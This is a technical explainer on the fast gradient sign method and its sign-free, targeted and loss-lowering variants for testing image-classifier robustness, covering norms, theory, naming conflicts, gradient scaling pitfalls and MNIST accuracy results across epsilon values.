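# The fast gradient sign method and its sign-free and reversed variants as tests of classifier robustness

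## What a gradient-sign attack does

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the input to a trained classifier, usually an image, so that the classifier gets it wrong. It moves every input feature by the same small amount, ε (epsilon), in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it for image recognition in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Researchers use it to test how robust a classifier is and to make training data for more robust ones. Some variants step along the gradient itself instead of using only its sign, and others step the opposite way so that the loss falls.

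### Classifier, loss and gradient

A classifier takes a list of numbers, the features, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. In an image, the features are pixel intensities, with one per pixel for grey images and three for colour. As Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the last stage of the network is usually a softmax, which turns raw scores (logits) into probabilities that sum to one. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

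The loss measures how poorly a prediction matches the true label. It is usually cross-entropy, which for a single input is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the true label. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

The loss depends on the network's weights and on the input. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards through the layers to compute the derivatives of the loss with respect to either. The input gradient, *g*, is the vector of derivatives with respect to each input feature, with the weights held fixed. If the component of *g* at some pixel is 6, brightening that pixel by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.006.

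Training and attacking use these derivatives in opposite ways. Training moves the weights to lower the loss, and an attack leaves the weights alone and moves the input to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both into one expression:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

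Here θ is the model's weights, *x* the input, *y* its true label, *J* the loss, and δ a change from the set *S* of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximization is the attack, which FGSM approximates in one step. Adversarial training tries to solve the whole optimization problem by training the model on perturbed inputs generated against its current weights.

### Adversarial examples and who can make them

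An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although a person would still give it the original label. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) call an attack's output a "candidate" adversarial image until the network misclassifies it. In a robustness test, the desired result is that the candidate fails to fool the network.

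FGSM is an evasion attack, which alters inputs to a trained model at test time, whereas a poisoning attack tampers with the data before training. Plain FGSM is also a white-box attack, because it needs *g* and the attacker must therefore know the model's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, but can still compute the perturbation on another model and try the result on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it has a fair chance of working because different models often misclassify the same adversarial example.

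In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, using box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that recomputes the gradient many times per image. This took too much computation for Goodfellow and colleagues, who wanted to train networks on adversarial examples and so needed new ones at every training step.

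### The algorithm

FGSM gets by with a single gradient. Given an input *x*, its label *y* and a value of ε, it runs as follows:

1. Forward pass: run *x* through the classifier to get the class probabilities.
2. Compute the loss *J*(θ, *x*, *y*).
3. Backward pass: propagate the derivatives back through every layer as far as the input, which gives *g*.
4. Replace each component of *g* by its sign: +1, −1, or 0 where the derivative is exactly zero.
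5. Multiply by ε.
6. Add the result to *x*.
7. Clip every feature to the valid range, for instance 0 to 1, so that the result is still an image.

In one line, with the clipping left out:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Step 4 discards the gradient's size at each pixel and keeps only its sign. This raises the loss the most within a per-pixel limit, as long as the loss is close to linear over the perturbation.

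The effect of a given ε depends on whether the code adds the perturbation before or after normalizing the pixels. In *Adversarial Example Generation*, a PyTorch tutorial (Inkawhich, 2018), the network takes pixels normalized by subtracting 0.1307 and dividing by 0.3081. The code undoes this normalization before adding the perturbation and reapplies it afterwards. If it added the perturbation to the normalized pixels instead, an ε of 0.1 would move each pixel by only 0.031 of its original range, and the model would appear more robust than it is.

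Captum, a PyTorch library with its own FGSM routine, leaves a feature unchanged unless the size of its derivative exceeds 10⁻⁶. The plain formula has no such threshold, so it moves a feature with a tiny derivative as far as one with a large derivative. When a model assigns the true label a probability near 1, the cross-entropy gradient can become very small for every pixel, and Captum's version may then change few pixels or none.

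The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, an image network from Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a sign step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person. The step raised the loss on the true label from 0.55 to at least 4.9, since at most 0.7% of the probability remained for "panda". The network classified the pattern of signs on its own as "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the noise produces the "gibbon" label only in combination with the panda photograph. This single example does not show how often the attack works.

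### How large is the change?

Two measures of size matter for these attacks. The ℓ∞ size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single feature. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of the whole change: square each feature's change, add them up, take the square root. (Carlini and Wagner also use ℓ0, the number of pixels changed, which is of little use for an attack that changes nearly all of them.)

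For a three-pixel image with input gradient *g* = (6, −3, 2) and ε = 0.07, the sign step adds (0.07, −0.07, 0.07). Its ℓ∞ norm is 0.07, and its ℓ2 norm is √(3 × 0.07²), or about 0.121. If the third pixel started at 0.97, clipping it at 1 would reduce its change to 0.03.

With *n* features, no clipping and no zero derivatives, a sign step of ℓ∞ size ε has an ℓ2 size of ε√*n*. For an image of 784 pixels, that is 28ε. An ε of 0.1 in ℓ∞ therefore allows a change 28 times as long, measured in ℓ2, as an ε of 0.1 in ℓ2. Comparing two attacks "at the same ε" means little without knowing which norm each ε refers to.

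Papers also state ε in different units. Digital images usually store each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many programs then divide by 255. On the resulting 0 to 1 scale, a change of eight brightness levels is 8/255, or about 0.031. Kurakin and colleagues state ε in levels, so their ε = 16 is about 0.063 on the 0 to 1 scale that Carlini and Wagner use. The 0.007 in the panda example is on neither scale, since one level is about 0.004 on the 0 to 1 scale. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that 0.007 matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers.

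### The variants

The table compares the sign step with its variants. In the last column, *g* is again (6, −3, 2), which has Euclidean length 7, and ε is 0.07.

| Step | New input | Change to the three pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Sign step (FGSM) | $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | (0.07, −0.07, 0.07) |
| Raw-gradient step | $x + c\,g$ | (0.06, −0.03, 0.02) if *c* = 0.01 |
| ℓ2-normalised step | $x + \epsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$ | (0.06, −0.03, 0.02) |
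| Loss-lowering step | $x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | (−0.07, 0.07, −0.07) |
| Targeted sign step | $x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t))$ | depends on the target label *t* |

The raw-gradient and ℓ2-normalised steps are sign-free, meaning they keep the relative sizes of the gradient's components, so the first pixel moves three times as far as the third. The two steps point in the same direction, but they are identical in the table only because *c* was chosen to make their lengths match. On an input where the gradient is a thousand times smaller, the raw-gradient step with the same *c* is also a thousand times smaller, while the ℓ2-normalised step still has length 0.07. The loss-lowering step also has a sign-free version, $x - \epsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$.

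The last two rows are easy to confuse because both carry a minus sign. Ordinary, untargeted FGSM raises the loss of the true label without aiming for a particular wrong label. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label *t*. With cross-entropy, the loss for *t* is minus the log of the probability of *t*, so the attack makes *t* more probable by lowering that loss. This requires a step against the gradient, which is why the formula has a minus sign. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes the targeted step as a single step of gradient descent on the target label's loss. For *t*, Kurakin and colleagues use either a random class or the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

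A loss-lowering step uses the same formula as a targeted step, but with the *true* label in place of the target *t*. It lowers the loss for the true label and so makes the classifier more confident in the right answer, which is the reverse of an attack. With two classes, the probability of the wrong class is one minus the probability of the right one, so the gradients of their losses point in opposite directions. A targeted step that lowers the loss for the wrong class is therefore exactly the ordinary FGSM step, which raises the loss for the true label.

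The sign can also cause mistakes in practice. Carlini and Wagner print only the targeted formula under the heading "Fast Gradient Sign", and a reader who takes *t* for the true label will lower the loss instead of raising it. In Captum, the `targeted` option switches the plus to a minus. Anyone who turns it on and passes in the true label will also lower the loss, with no warning.

### Conflicting names

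These steps have no standard names. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) introduced the scaled raw gradient as the "fast gradient value" (FGV) in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, and shortened the sign method to FGS. They reasoned that pixels with larger derivatives should change more if the aim is to raise the loss with little distortion. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) use "fast gradient method" (FGM) for the ℓ2-normalised step in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, and the attack library Foolbox does the same.

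In another library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, "Fast Gradient Method" covers several norms and defaults to ℓ∞, so someone who runs "FGM" with the default settings is running FGSM. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) has the opposite mismatch. Its section titled "Fast Gradient Sign Method" gives the formula for the raw-gradient step, without the sign function.

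*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, credits Kurakin and colleagues with the names "Fast Gradient L2", for the ℓ2-normalised step, and "Fast Gradient L∞", for a step that divides the gradient by its largest component. The second name is easily taken to mean FGSM, but the step is different. On the three pixels it gives (0.07, −0.035, 0.023), which has the same ℓ∞ size as the sign step but moves only one pixel the full distance. Where a paper prints the formula, it is safer to rely on that than on the name.

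### Repeating the step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small sign steps instead of a single large one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The superscript *t* counts steps, and α is the length of each step. The projection Π returns the input to the allowed region, which for an ℓ∞ limit means clipping every feature to within ε of its original value. PGD recomputes the gradient at each new point $x^t$. Mądry and colleagues print the rule with a plain *x* inside the gradient, which could suggest that the gradient is computed only once; *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) writes it with $x^t$.

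Kurakin and colleagues had used nearly the same procedure as PGD under the name "basic iterative method", starting from the clean image and changing each pixel by one brightness level per step. Mądry and colleagues start from random points inside the allowed region and restart many times. Foolbox defaults to 40 steps of ε/30 each, so a run takes about forty times as much computation as FGSM. PGD is identical to FGSM when it uses a single step, α = ε and no random start.

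*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. FGSM remains the quick first test, and it is well suited to testing what the sign contributes because the whole attack is a single step along the sign of the gradient.

### What experiments measure, and on which images

Papers usually report accuracy under attack, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack at a given ε. Inkawhich's script, for example, skips any image that the model got wrong before the attack but still divides by the full size of the test set, so those images count as errors at every ε. Some papers instead report a success rate, which is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong.

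Four collections of labelled images come up again and again:

- MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in grey, at 28 × 28 pixels. Its pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, which is why people can still read the digits after changes as large as ε = 0.25.
- Fashion-MNIST keeps MNIST's format and its ten classes but shows items of clothing, which are harder to tell apart.
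- CIFAR-10 consists of small colour images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32 × 32 pixels or 3,072 numbers each.
- ImageNet, in the version that most attack papers use, sorts large photographs into 1,000 classes, with 50,000 validation images for testing.

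## Theory: which step raises the loss most

The direction in which a function rises fastest depends on how distance is measured, because "fastest" means the greatest rise per unit of distance. The gradient points in that direction when distance is Euclidean, as textbooks usually assume. If the step is instead limited in each feature separately, the direction of fastest rise is the vector of the gradient's signs.

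### The best step under each limit

For a small change δ to the input, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the loss with a linear function:

$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + g\cdot\delta, \qquad g\cdot\delta = g_1\delta_1 + \dots + g_n\delta_n$$

The dot product *g*·δ is the first-order gain, the rise in loss that the step would cause if the loss were linear. The attacker wants the largest gain from a step of limited size.

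Under an ℓ∞ limit, each feature can move by up to ε independently of the others, so the problem splits into *n* separate ones. The term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has size ε and the same sign as $g_i$, and it then equals $\epsilon|g_i|$. Doing this for every feature gives the step ε·sign(*g*), with a gain of ε‖*g*‖₁, where ‖*g*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. Even a feature with a tiny derivative moves the full distance, because moving it doesn't reduce how far the others can move. Where a derivative is exactly zero, any movement within the limit is equally good, as *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) points out for the corresponding problem of minimizing a function. FGSM doesn't move such features, so its step is then one of many optimal steps.

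An ℓ2 limit applies to all the features together, so a larger change to one leaves less room to change the others. The dot product equals ‖*g*‖₂‖δ‖₂cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the step, so the best step points along the gradient (θ = 0) and has the full allowed length ε. This is the ℓ2-normalised step ε*g*/‖*g*‖₂, and its gain is ε‖*g*‖₂.

An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes. Each unit of change to feature *i* can raise the loss by $|g_i|$, so the attacker should put the entire change into the feature with the largest absolute derivative. This raises the loss by ε‖*g*‖∞, which is ε times that absolute derivative. If several features tie, any split of the change among them works equally well.

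All three are cases of one formula, which comes from Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*. Define the ℓp size of a change as $(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. The best step of ℓp size ε is then

$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\lVert g\rVert_q}\right)^{1/(p-1)}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

and its first-order gain is ε‖*g*‖_q. Lyu and colleagues solved the problem with a Lagrange multiplier. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved the formula from Hölder's inequality, by which *g*·δ can never exceed ‖δ‖_p‖*g*‖_q.

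The exponent 1/(*p* − 1) controls how much the size of a derivative matters. At *p* = 2 it is 1, and features move in proportion to their derivatives. As *p* grows it approaches 0, which makes every factor in the bracket 1 and leaves only the signs. As *p* falls towards 1 the exponent grows without bound, and the largest derivative takes the whole budget. (When Lyu and colleagues write out the ℓ1 case they omit the absolute value and the sign, so their version picks the wrong feature if the largest derivative is negative. Roth and colleagues have it right.)

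The norm with index *q* is the dual of the norm with index *p*. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals, and ℓ2 is its own. The result appears as a lemma in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018), which states that, to first order, an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient.

The same arithmetic applies when an optimiser moves a network's weights to lower the loss. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) lists the steepest descent method for each norm: ordinary gradient descent for ℓ2, sign descent for ℓ∞, and coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, for ℓ1. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) derives the sign rule from the same dual norm. The sign step therefore follows from limiting each coordinate separately, in training as well as in attacks.

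### A worked example with four features

Take an input with four features, gradient *g* = (0.6, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1) and ε = 0.1. The gradient has ℓ1 norm 1.2, ℓ2 norm 0.707 and ℓ∞ norm 0.6.

| Step | Change to the four features | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | First-order gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Raw-gradient step, 0.1·*g* | (0.06, −0.03, 0.02, −0.01) | 0.06 | 0.071 | 0.05 |
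| ℓ2-normalised step of length 0.1 | (0.085, −0.042, 0.028, −0.014) | 0.085 | 0.1 | 0.071 |
| Raw gradient rescaled to ℓ∞ size 0.1 | (0.1, −0.05, 0.033, −0.017) | 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.083 |
| Raw gradient rescaled to ℓ2 size 0.2 | (0.17, −0.085, 0.057, −0.028) | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.141 |
| Largest derivative only | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The sign step gains 0.12 and the raw step 0.1·*g* gains 0.05, but this comparison is hardly fair because the raw step has both a smaller largest change and a smaller Euclidean length. Rescaling the raw step until its largest change is also 0.1 raises its gain to 0.083, which is still less than the sign step's. Rescaling it to the sign step's Euclidean length of 0.2 raises its gain to 0.141. It then exceeds the sign step's gain by moving the first feature by 0.17, which is more than the ℓ∞ limit of 0.1.

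If the two steps must instead have the same ℓ1 size, the sign step does even worse. Its ℓ1 size is 0.4. Putting all 0.4 into the first feature would raise the loss by 0.24, twice as much as the sign step does, but that single change would be very visible.

Which step is "stronger" therefore depends on which norm the experimenter uses to make the steps equal in size, and a paper that compares a sign attack with a sign-free one has to state that norm. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one norm to another. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treat the norm as a stand-in for how easily people notice a change, but leave open which norm, if any, matches human perception.

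Clipping can turn the raw-gradient step into the sign step. Suppose an attacker takes the raw step of length 0.2 and then limits each feature's change to 0.1. Only the first feature exceeds the limit, and clipping it reduces the gain from 0.141 to 0.100. A larger multiplier of 0.5 gives the clipped step (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.05), which gains 0.115. With a multiplier of 1, all four features reach the limit and the result is exactly the sign step. Roth and colleagues prove more generally that as a step along the gradient gets longer, its projection back onto the allowed ℓp region approaches the best first-order step for that region. A "raw-gradient" attack with a large multiplier and per-feature clipping may therefore be effectively the same as FGSM.

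### The angle between the gradient and its sign

The cosine of the angle between *g* and sign(*g*) measures how far the sign step departs from the gradient's direction. With no zero derivatives it is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g\cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)}{\lVert g\rVert_2\,\lVert \mathrm{sign}(g)\rVert_2} = \frac{\lVert g\rVert_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

For the four features this is 1.2/(2 × 0.707) = 0.85, an angle of about 32°. The formula appears in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021), which proposes attacks without the sign. The printed version mistakenly extends the root sign over ‖*g*‖₂ as well as the number of features.

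The cosine of the angle between the sign step and the gradient is 1 when all derivatives have the same size, and it approaches 1/√*n* when one derivative is much larger than the rest. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a two-feature gradient, (0.5, 0.1), for which the angle is 33.7°.

The cosine is also the fraction of the largest possible gain that the sign step achieves at a given Euclidean length. In the example, the sign step gains 0.12 out of a possible 0.141, or 85%. Cheng and colleagues describe the angle as a bias that the sign introduces, which is fair when comparing steps of equal ℓ2 length. But among single steps of equal ℓ∞ size, the sign step raises a linear loss the most, so the angle does not reduce its gain.

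If the derivatives followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the cosine would be close to √(2/π), or 0.80, with many features. At equal ℓ2 length, the sign step would then raise the loss about a fifth less than the raw gradient step. A more uneven gradient would have a lower cosine. At equal ℓ∞ size, the largest derivative limits the length of the raw step. On an image of 3,072 numbers, that derivative would typically be almost four times the standard deviation, so the raw step would raise the loss only about a third as much as the sign step.

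### Why the gain grows with the number of features

MIT's *Lecture 11* works through the simplest case, a linear model with output *w*·*x*. Its gradient is the weight vector *w* at every input, so a sign step raises the output by exactly ε‖*w*‖₁. If the *n* weights have average magnitude *m*, this equals ε*mn*. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the change in output grows as features are added, even though ε stays the same, because many changes too small to notice add up to a large one.

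With random noise of the same size, the effects of the features tend to cancel. Suppose each feature independently moves by +ε or −ε with equal probability. The four-feature example then has sixteen possible sign patterns. Seven raise the linearised loss, seven lower it, and two leave it unchanged because 0.6 equals 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1. Only one pattern gives the full increase of 0.12. The average change is zero, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is ε‖*g*‖₂ = 0.071.

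The gap between the effects of aligned and random signs widens as the number of features, *n*, grows. The table shows the change in a linear model's output at ε = 0.1, first with every weight of size 0.05 and then with weights that shrink as 1/√*n*. The figures for random signs are standard deviations.

| Features | Sign step, weights 0.05 | Random signs, weights 0.05 | Sign step, weights 1/√*n* | Random signs, weights 1/√*n* |
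|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 3.9 | 0.14 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 15.4 | 0.28 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| 150,528 (a 224 × 224 colour image) | 753 | 1.9 | 38.8 | 0.1 |

In every row the sign step moves the output √*n* times as far as typical random noise. (When the weights differ in size, the ratio is √*n* times the cosine.)

The last two columns reflect a correction by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues to Goodfellow and colleagues' estimate of linear growth, which assumes that the average weight stays the same size as features are added. In practice, people give neurons with more inputs smaller initial weights, so that their outputs stay at roughly the same scale. The typical weight then shrinks as 1/√*n*, and the gain grows as √*n* instead of *n*. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for a wide class of networks at initialisation. In their experiments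 the dependence remained after training, though stronger regularisation weakened and eventually removed it.

Training on random noise can't replace training on FGSM examples either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network, which is piecewise linear, on MNIST digits with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

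### Where the sign step is exact

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes. It labels them *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and its loss is ln(1 + exp(−*y*(*w*·*x* + *b*))). This loss is curved, but it depends on the input only through the single linear quantity *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*), and it always rises as that quantity falls. To maximise the loss, the attacker only has to minimise a linear function, and the sign step does that exactly. The worst possible loss within the ℓ∞ limit is therefore

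$$\ln\!\big(1+\exp(-y(w\cdot x+b)+\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this expression. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) starts from the same expression, omitting the constant *b*, to analyse adversarial training on a linear model without approximating the attack.

The four-feature gradient can come from such a model. Let *y* = +1 and *w* = (−1.2, 0.6, −0.4, 0.2), and suppose the model gives the true label a probability of *p* = 0.5. The gradient of the loss is then −*y*(1 − *p*)*w* = (0.6, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1). The sign step lowers *w*·*x* + *b* by 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24, which raises the loss from 0.693 to 0.820. This rise of 0.127 is slightly more than the first-order gain of 0.12. The first-order calculation only approximates the size of the rise, but it gives exactly the right step, since no other change of at most 0.1 per feature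 raises the loss more.

The step also remains optimal when pixel values are clipped to a valid range. Each feature has its own limit, so when clipping shortens one feature's movement, the others still cannot move any further. An ℓ2 step limits the total length across all features, so if clipping shortens it, a better step would use the remaining length to move other features further.

The sign step is exactly optimal in few other cases. With three or more classes, even a linear model's loss depends on several weight vectors, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that a single perturbation usually cannot align with all of them. Lyu and colleagues make a similar point about linear regression when the loss is the length of the error. Finding the worst perturbation then means maximising a convex function, a problem with no simple general solution. For deep networks, the sign step is best only for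 the linearised loss.

### What sets the length of the raw gradient

The length of *g* can vary for reasons that have little to do with how easily a perturbation could make the classifier mislabel the input, and the size of a raw-gradient step *c*·*g* varies with it.

One of them is confidence. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class *i* and $p_i$ for its probability. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the cross-entropy gradient as

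$$g = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

The input gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients. Each weight is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the first class is correct, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give weights of (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and probabilities of 0.997, 0.002 and 0.001 give weights of (−0.003, 0.002, 0.001). If the logits' gradients are the same in both cases, the second input gradient points in the same direction as the first but is one hundredth as long.

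In the two-class example, if *w* stays the same but the input's true label has a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.5, the factor 1 − *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.01 and the gradient becomes (0.012, −0.006, 0.004, −0.002). The raw step 0.1·*g* now moves the first feature by 0.0012 instead of 0.06. Its first-order gain falls from 0.05 to 0.00002, a factor of 2,500, because both the step and the slope are fifty times smaller. The sign step still moves every feature by 0.1, so its first-order gain falls only by a factor of fifty, to 0.0024.

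So a raw-gradient attack with a fixed multiplier moves confident inputs the least, although these usually need the largest push. The measured robustness also depends on the arbitrary scale of the logits. Croce and Hein observe that multiplying all logits by a constant leaves every decision of the classifier unchanged. With two classes, a probability of 0.99 for the true class means that its logit is 4.6 higher than the other. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises this lead to 46 and shrinks the gradient to about 10⁻¹⁹ of *w*. A raw-gradient step is then too small to find the classifier's mistakes, even though they are the same as before.

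Measured gradients are very short. *Gradient Attacks*, a tutorial by AI Village, reports Euclidean lengths from 0.000002 to 0.003 for some CIFAR-10 images, in a space where two points are typically 18 to 40 apart. *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (Liu and Tsang, 2020) reports that most gradient components on MNIST lie between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. One brightness level is about 0.004, which is 40 to 400 times as large. A raw gradient step with a multiplier of 0.1 would therefore be too small to change an 8-bit image.

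Taking the sign (or dividing by the length) removes this dependence only while the computer gets the signs right. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the true class leads by about 17 in logits, its computed probability rounds to exactly 1 and the first term of the gradient formula becomes zero. The remaining terms can have the wrong signs. With a lead of around 100, they too round to zero, and sign(*g*) is zero everywhere. Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM at first failed on networks with defensive distillation, which produces very large logits, because almost all the gradients were zero.

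Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace the numerical error to the factor 1 − *p*. While the model still classifies the input correctly, the most important part of the gradient is 1 − *p* times the gradient of the gap between the two highest logits. As this product shrinks, a rounding error of fixed size becomes a larger share of it, and once the product rounds to zero, the relative error is 100%. To reduce the error, they use the gap between the top two logits to rescale the logits before computing the loss.

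Batch averaging also shortens the gradient. By default, PyTorch and TensorFlow average the loss over a batch of *N* images, which divides each image's gradient by *N*. For the original four-feature input in a batch of 128, the computed gradient is (0.0047, −0.0023, 0.0016, −0.0008). The raw step with a multiplier of 0.1 then raises that input's own loss by 0.0004 instead of 0.05, while the sign step is unchanged and still raises it by 0.12. Summing the losses instead of averaging them avoids this division.

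Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect on four ImageNet classifiers. Against InceptionV3, PGD with an ℓ2 limit succeeded on 94.54% of images when they attacked one image at a time and on 85.47% in batches of 128. When they summed the losses, batch size no longer mattered. The drop is a little surprising because their ℓ2 attack divides the gradient by its length, which should cancel the 1/*N*. They attribute it to vanishing gradients, and the exact formula indeed can't explain it. The cause could be rounding, or the small constant that many programs add to the length to avoid dividing by zero, which matters when the gradient is very short. The effect was weaker for their sign-based attacks, which fits either explanation.

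### The opposite step

Replacing δ by −δ reverses the sign of *g*·δ. The linear approximation therefore predicts that the reversed step −ε·sign(*g*) lowers the loss by ε‖*g*‖₁, as much as FGSM raises it. This is the largest predicted decrease for any step of the same ℓ∞ size, and it equals 0.12 in the four-feature example. The ℓ2-normalised step and its reverse are also predicted to change the loss by equal and opposite amounts.

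Curvature breaks the symmetry. The next term of the Taylor expansion involves *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input:

$$J(x\pm\delta) \approx J(x) \pm g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

The last term is the same for both steps, so if it is positive, it increases the rise and reduces the fall. In the logistic model, starting from a probability of 0.5, the sign step raises the loss by 0.127 and the opposite step lowers it by 0.113. With ε = 0.5, the rise is 0.77 and the fall is 0.43, while the linear prediction is 0.6 for both.

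The loss may also have positive curvature in deep networks. Cross-entropy is a convex (upward-curving) function of the logits. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the logits are linear in the input as long as the same units stay active. Within such a region, the loss is convex in the input, and a step raises it at least as much as the reverse step lowers it. This guarantee no longer holds if either step crosses into another region.

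The loss can rise much more than it can fall on inputs that the model classifies correctly with high confidence, because cross-entropy cannot go below zero. Take a logistic model with 784 weights of size 0.05, an input whose true label has a probability of 0.99, and ε = 0.25. The sign step shifts the logit by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8, which reduces the probability of the true label to about 0.005 and raises the loss from 0.01 to 5.2. The opposite step from the same input can lower the loss by at most 0.01. The linear prediction is a change of 0.098 in either direction, which is about fifty times too small for the rise and ten times too large for the fall.

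That example uses a large ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues focused on perturbations too small to notice. The first-order term seemed to dominate in their experiments, although they acknowledge that higher-order terms could in principle outweigh it for any step of finite size. The prediction of equal rise and fall should therefore hold best when ε is small and the model is unsure about the input.

Clipping to the valid pixel range breaks the symmetry between the sign step and its reverse, even when the loss is perfectly linear. A pixel at 0 can only get brighter and a pixel at 1 can only get darker, so each can move in only one of the two steps. Suppose the first three of the four features are at 0 and the fourth is at 0.5. The sign step can raise the first and third and lower the fourth, but it cannot lower the second, so it raises the loss by 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.09. The reverse step can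 move only the second and fourth, and it lowers the loss by 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. If the four features started at 0, 1, 0 and 1, the sign step would raise the loss by the full 0.12 and the reverse step would do nothing. On MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to 0 or 1, this affects almost the whole image.

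## Experiments that vary epsilon on undefended classifiers

Accuracy would not fall in proportion to ε even if the loss rose in proportion to it, because a correct prediction becomes wrong only when another class overtakes the true one. As a simple example, the script in Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial attacks a small undefended convolutional network on all 10,000 MNIST test digits, at seven values of ε on the 0 to 1 scale.

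| ε | Digits still correct | Accuracy | Lost since the previous ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,873 | 98.7% | |
| 0.05 | 9,630 | 96.3% | 243 |
| 0.10 | 9,059 | 90.6% | 571 |
| 0.15 | 7,793 | 77.9% | 1,266 |
| 0.20 | 5,579 | 55.8% | 2,214 |
| 0.25 | 3,254 | 32.5% | 2,325 |
| 0.30 | 1,654 | 16.5% | 1,600 |

Each digit has a threshold, the smallest ε at which the sign step changes its label. If digits stay misclassified at every ε above their threshold, the accuracy at a given ε is the share of digits whose threshold is larger than that ε. The last column therefore approximates the distribution of thresholds over the test set. Few digits change label below 0.05, more than half of the losses fall between 0.15 and 0.25, and the median threshold is about 0.21.

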